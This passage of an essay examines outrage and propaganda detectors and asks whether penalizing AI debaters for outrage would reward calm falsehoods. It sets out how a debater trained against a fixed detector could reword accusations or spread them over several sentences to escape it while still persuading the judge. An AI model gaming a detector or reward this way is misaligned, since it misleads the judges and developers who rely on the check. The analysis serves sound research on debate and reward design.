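| Any moral content | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The score in the last row is less reassuring than it looks. The published figures imply that about 79 percent of the tweets counted as moral, so a program that flagged every tweet would also have scored 0.88.

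The software probably loses some accuracy between platforms because moral language changes with the subject. *What does a text classifier learn about morality?* (2023) studied this change across seven topics on Twitter. A debate about kidney sales would be a new subject for software trained on the Kavanaugh hearings, and a debate speech is also much longer than a tweet.

### Word lists, trained classifiers and language models

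Word lists are the oldest method and the easiest to fool. Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025), in *The Moralization Corpus*, used a list of about 3,000 morality-related words to find passages in German newspapers, parliamentary debates and other texts. They then checked whether each passage used a moral value to support a demand, and in most of the collection only 18 percent did. Word lists can't make this distinction, because a sentence about researchers collecting data on child poverty can contain the same words as one that attacks a mayor for ignoring it.

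People find the distinction difficult too. When three experts reread the supposedly neutral passages in one part of the collection, they and their colleagues identified 278 more cases of moralizing.

Whether language models detect moral content better than people do depends on how researchers define the right answer. Skórski and Landowska counted a post as moral if any one labeller thought so, and by that standard Claude Sonnet 4 missed 65 percent of the tweets about sanctity. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) compared the same model and two others with the labellers themselves, and found that the models missed far fewer moral signals. A model that agrees with the majority of labellers appears to miss many moral posts under the first standard but may score well under the second.

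Other software looks for propaganda techniques, of which "loaded language" (words chosen for their emotional force) is the closest to outrage. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) trained a separate classifier for each of six techniques. The average F1 was 0.82 for judging whole sentences, but the score was only 0.30 for marking the exact phrase.

Language models used to be very poor at this. In *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?* (2025), Claude 3 Opus scored at most 0.29 on loaded language, whereas trained classifiers from 2020 scored 0.75 to 0.80. On the same technique, *Unmasking Propaganda* (2026) reports 0.89 for a later Claude Sonnet model and 0.49 for the much older GPT-3.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an overall F1 of 0.64, with 78 percent recall and 54 percent precision, so nearly half of its flags were wrong. The studies used different texts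 and labels, so their scores can't be used to rank the models, and the newest models may do better than any of these.

### Moral, angry and true

Even a perfect outrage detector would flag many true statements. Jigsaw, the Google unit that helped make the inoculation videos, has an experimental classifier for moral outrage. *Why Reform Stalls*, by Doriscar, Brady and colleagues, applied it to YouTube comments on videos of police violence. The classifier agreed with human coders 80 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent expected by chance.

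The classifier flagged comments such as "They murdered him on camera and walked free" and "This is a clear abuse of power." (The researchers reworded the comments to protect the writers.) A court could find both accusations true. The classifier did not flag a comment whose writer promised to laugh at the next beating of a police officer. That may be the correct label, since the writer isn't condemning anyone, but few people would consider that comment more decent than the two flagged ones.

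Outrage is a weak sign of falsehood. McLoughlin and colleagues found that the odds that a Twitter reply to a news link expressed outrage were on average 1.86 times as high when the link came from an untrustworthy source. If 20 percent of replies to trustworthy links express outrage, then about 32 percent of replies to untrustworthy links do. If the two kinds of reply are also equally common, 39 percent of the outraged replies are responses to trustworthy news.

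In one experiment, 745 people rated the accuracy of 20 true and false headlines, some of them chosen to provoke outrage. They told true headlines from false ones about equally well whether or not the headlines were outrageous. A judge who marked down every outrageous headline would have marked down true ones too.

Detectors also flag words that are harmless in context. Jose and colleagues found that their detector flagged a report that sugar prices were "languishing", a reporter's remark that fans had called a goalkeeper useless, and a prayer for "our state" after an earthquake. A debater who has to quote an ugly memo, or report how many people died, would be flagged in the same way.

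### Bias by political side and dialect

Brady and colleagues found that groups of five labellers that mixed liberals and conservatives were about as consistent as groups from one side (0.69 against 0.70). The two sides therefore seem to recognize outrage in much the same way.

But the software could still learn a bias from the mix of examples. Liberal users wrote the tweets about the ban on transgender soldiers, and 53 percent of those tweets expressed outrage. Conservatives wrote the tweets about Jussie Smollett, an actor whom police accused of staging an attack on himself, and 23 percent of those did. A program trained on these tweets might treat words that are common in the first dispute as signs of outrage, and flag a calm tweet about the ban.

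*Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter*, a study by another team, scored about 4,100 users with a published outrage estimator. Users who were more exposed to politicians' misinformation had slightly higher outrage scores (a coefficient of 0.107). The coefficient rose to 0.329 when the researchers controlled for ideology. The rise hints at a political difference, because it occurs when the political side with more exposure gets lower outrage scores than the other side at the same level of exposure. That side may write more calmly, or the software may miss some of its outrage. The coefficients don't distinguish between these explanations.

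None of these checks covers dialect. Brady and colleagues trained their software on the consensus of its labellers, though they acknowledge that social groups and individuals may express outrage in different ways. Labellers can also misread strangers. A 2023 study by Brady and colleagues found that readers thought the writers of tweets were angrier than the writers said they were. In a school debate with penalties based on such labels, a student could lose points for talking the way people do at home. Before using any detector, a developer or league could write versions of the same argument in several dialects and for both political sides, then compare the scores.

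### Subtracting points for outrage

The simplest penalty reduces a debater's reward in proportion to its outrage score:

reward = chance of winning − weight × outrage score

Suppose two AI debaters argue about whether a factory's safety record is acceptable. The honest one has to report that workers died and that managers knew of the danger, so the software gives it an outrage score of 0.7 out of 1. Its opponent falsely claims that the record is normal for the industry and scores 0.1. The honest debater wins 65 percent of the time.

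| Weight | Honest debater's reward | Dishonest debater's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 0.25 | 0.475 | 0.325 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.275 |

When the penalty weight is above 0.5, the dishonest debater earns more even though it still loses most of its debates. A system trained on these rewards would learn to favor calm lies. The threshold is the difference in the debaters' chances of winning divided by the difference in their outrage scores, here 0.30 ÷ 0.60. A smaller penalty is therefore enough to favor the dishonest debater when the truth is more shocking and the judge is less sure.

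The penalty works as intended when the dishonest side is the indignant one. If a false accuser wins 60 percent of the time with a score of 0.8, and an honest opponent wins 40 percent with a score of 0.2, any weight above about 0.33 gives the honest side the higher reward. A weight between 0.33 and 0.5 would give the right result in both examples. But with other figures no single weight would suit both, and a developer could choose the right weight for each debate only by already knowing who was honest.

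If each debater is penalized only for its own outrage, debate is no longer zero-sum, because both can score higher if both stay bland. A developer can restore the zero-sum rule by giving each side's penalty to its opponent as a bonus, but in the factory example this halves the tipping point to 0.25.

### Keeping the accusation and dropping the words

A debater that loses points for outrage can reword an accusation instead of dropping it. "Only a monster would weigh Johnny's life against a budget" would probably score high for outrage. "My opponent has now told you what she thinks Johnny is worth" contains no angry words, and it may do the opponent more harm because it sounds like a summary. Jose and colleagues' detectors read one sentence at a time, so a debater could also spread an accusation over several sentences that each look harmless.

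The same researchers come closest to testing a penalty. They asked Llama 3.1 to write propaganda articles, which used the techniques an average of 24.1 times each. They then trained the model on pairs of articles about the same subject, one plain and one propagandistic, with a method that rewards the plain version and penalizes the other. After training, the average fell to 1.8, and the share of articles that their detector classified as propaganda fell from 77 percent to 10 percent.

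This doesn't seem to have been a trick of wording, because two people read 50 of the new articles without knowing their origin, and one judged 49 to be free of propaganda and the other all 50. But the researchers did not reward the model for persuading anyone or measure whether its articles still persuaded. A debater that needs votes has a reason to look for phrases that sway the judge and escape the detector. Training against a fixed detector would also give it many chances to find them.

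Telling debaters to argue fairly takes less work than training them to, but it may fail when another instruction conflicts with it. Jose and colleagues told GPT-4o to be factual and not to produce propaganda, then asked it for propaganda. Their detector classified 99 percent of the results as propaganda.

### Flags, restatements and audits

Software could also help without taking away points, by marking each outraged sentence for the judge, as Khan and colleagues marked the quotations that really came from the story. But their tool checked a fact, and an outrage flag would only identify a tone. If nearly half the flags were wrong, as with Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges would learn to ignore them or hold them against honest speakers. In the detective-story debates, judges who correctly named the side using a biased style were no better at finding the culprit. A more useful flag might prompt the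 judge to check whether the marked sentence gives a reason.

Another option is to ask the speaker to restate the flagged sentence as a checkable claim. A lawyer who says that Ford's managers "let him burn" could say instead that they knew the tank leaked in low-speed crash tests and postponed a cheap fix. An honest speaker loses one turn but ends up with a stronger argument. A speaker with no facts to support the accusation has to drop it or invent one, which the opponent can attack. Because the speaker does the rewriting, no claim disappears by accident, as it might when a model rewrites the speech.

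This works less well when the flagged claim is purely moral, because nobody can check a claim such as "a human body should never be for sale." The rule could require a reason instead, such as what would happen to sellers, but a sincere opponent may believe that selling a body is wrong in itself. A debater should be allowed to say so once and leave the judge to weigh it.

The third use is to audit verdicts. A developer would run the detector on many finished debates whose right answers are known, and check how much more often indignant debaters win than calm ones when arguing for the wrong answer. Detector errors matter less in an audit than in the other uses. Brady and colleagues suggest that their classifier may be more reliable for tracking changes within a sample than for any single estimate.

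Errors still blur the result. Suppose that half of the speeches are outraged and that the software is right 75 percent of the time about both kinds. If outrage really adds 10 points to a debater's chance of winning, the audit will show only 5:

10 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 5

With enough debates, a developer could use the software to audit whether outrage helps the wrong side win, and people could label a sample to correct the software's estimate. Debaters would have no reason to disguise their outrage as long as the audit didn't affect their rewards. If the audit showed that outrage was winning debates for the wrong side, the developer could retrain the judge before considering a penalty on the debaters.

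None of the studies described here tested an outrage penalty, a flag or a request to restate the claim in a debate between AI systems. The experiment proposed earlier, about Johnny and the hospital equipment, could test all three by adding three groups of judges. One would read the debate with flags, another would read it after the accuser had restated the claim, and the third would judge debaters trained under a penalty. Since the accuser would be right in half of the cases, the results would also show how often each remedy suppressed a true accusation.
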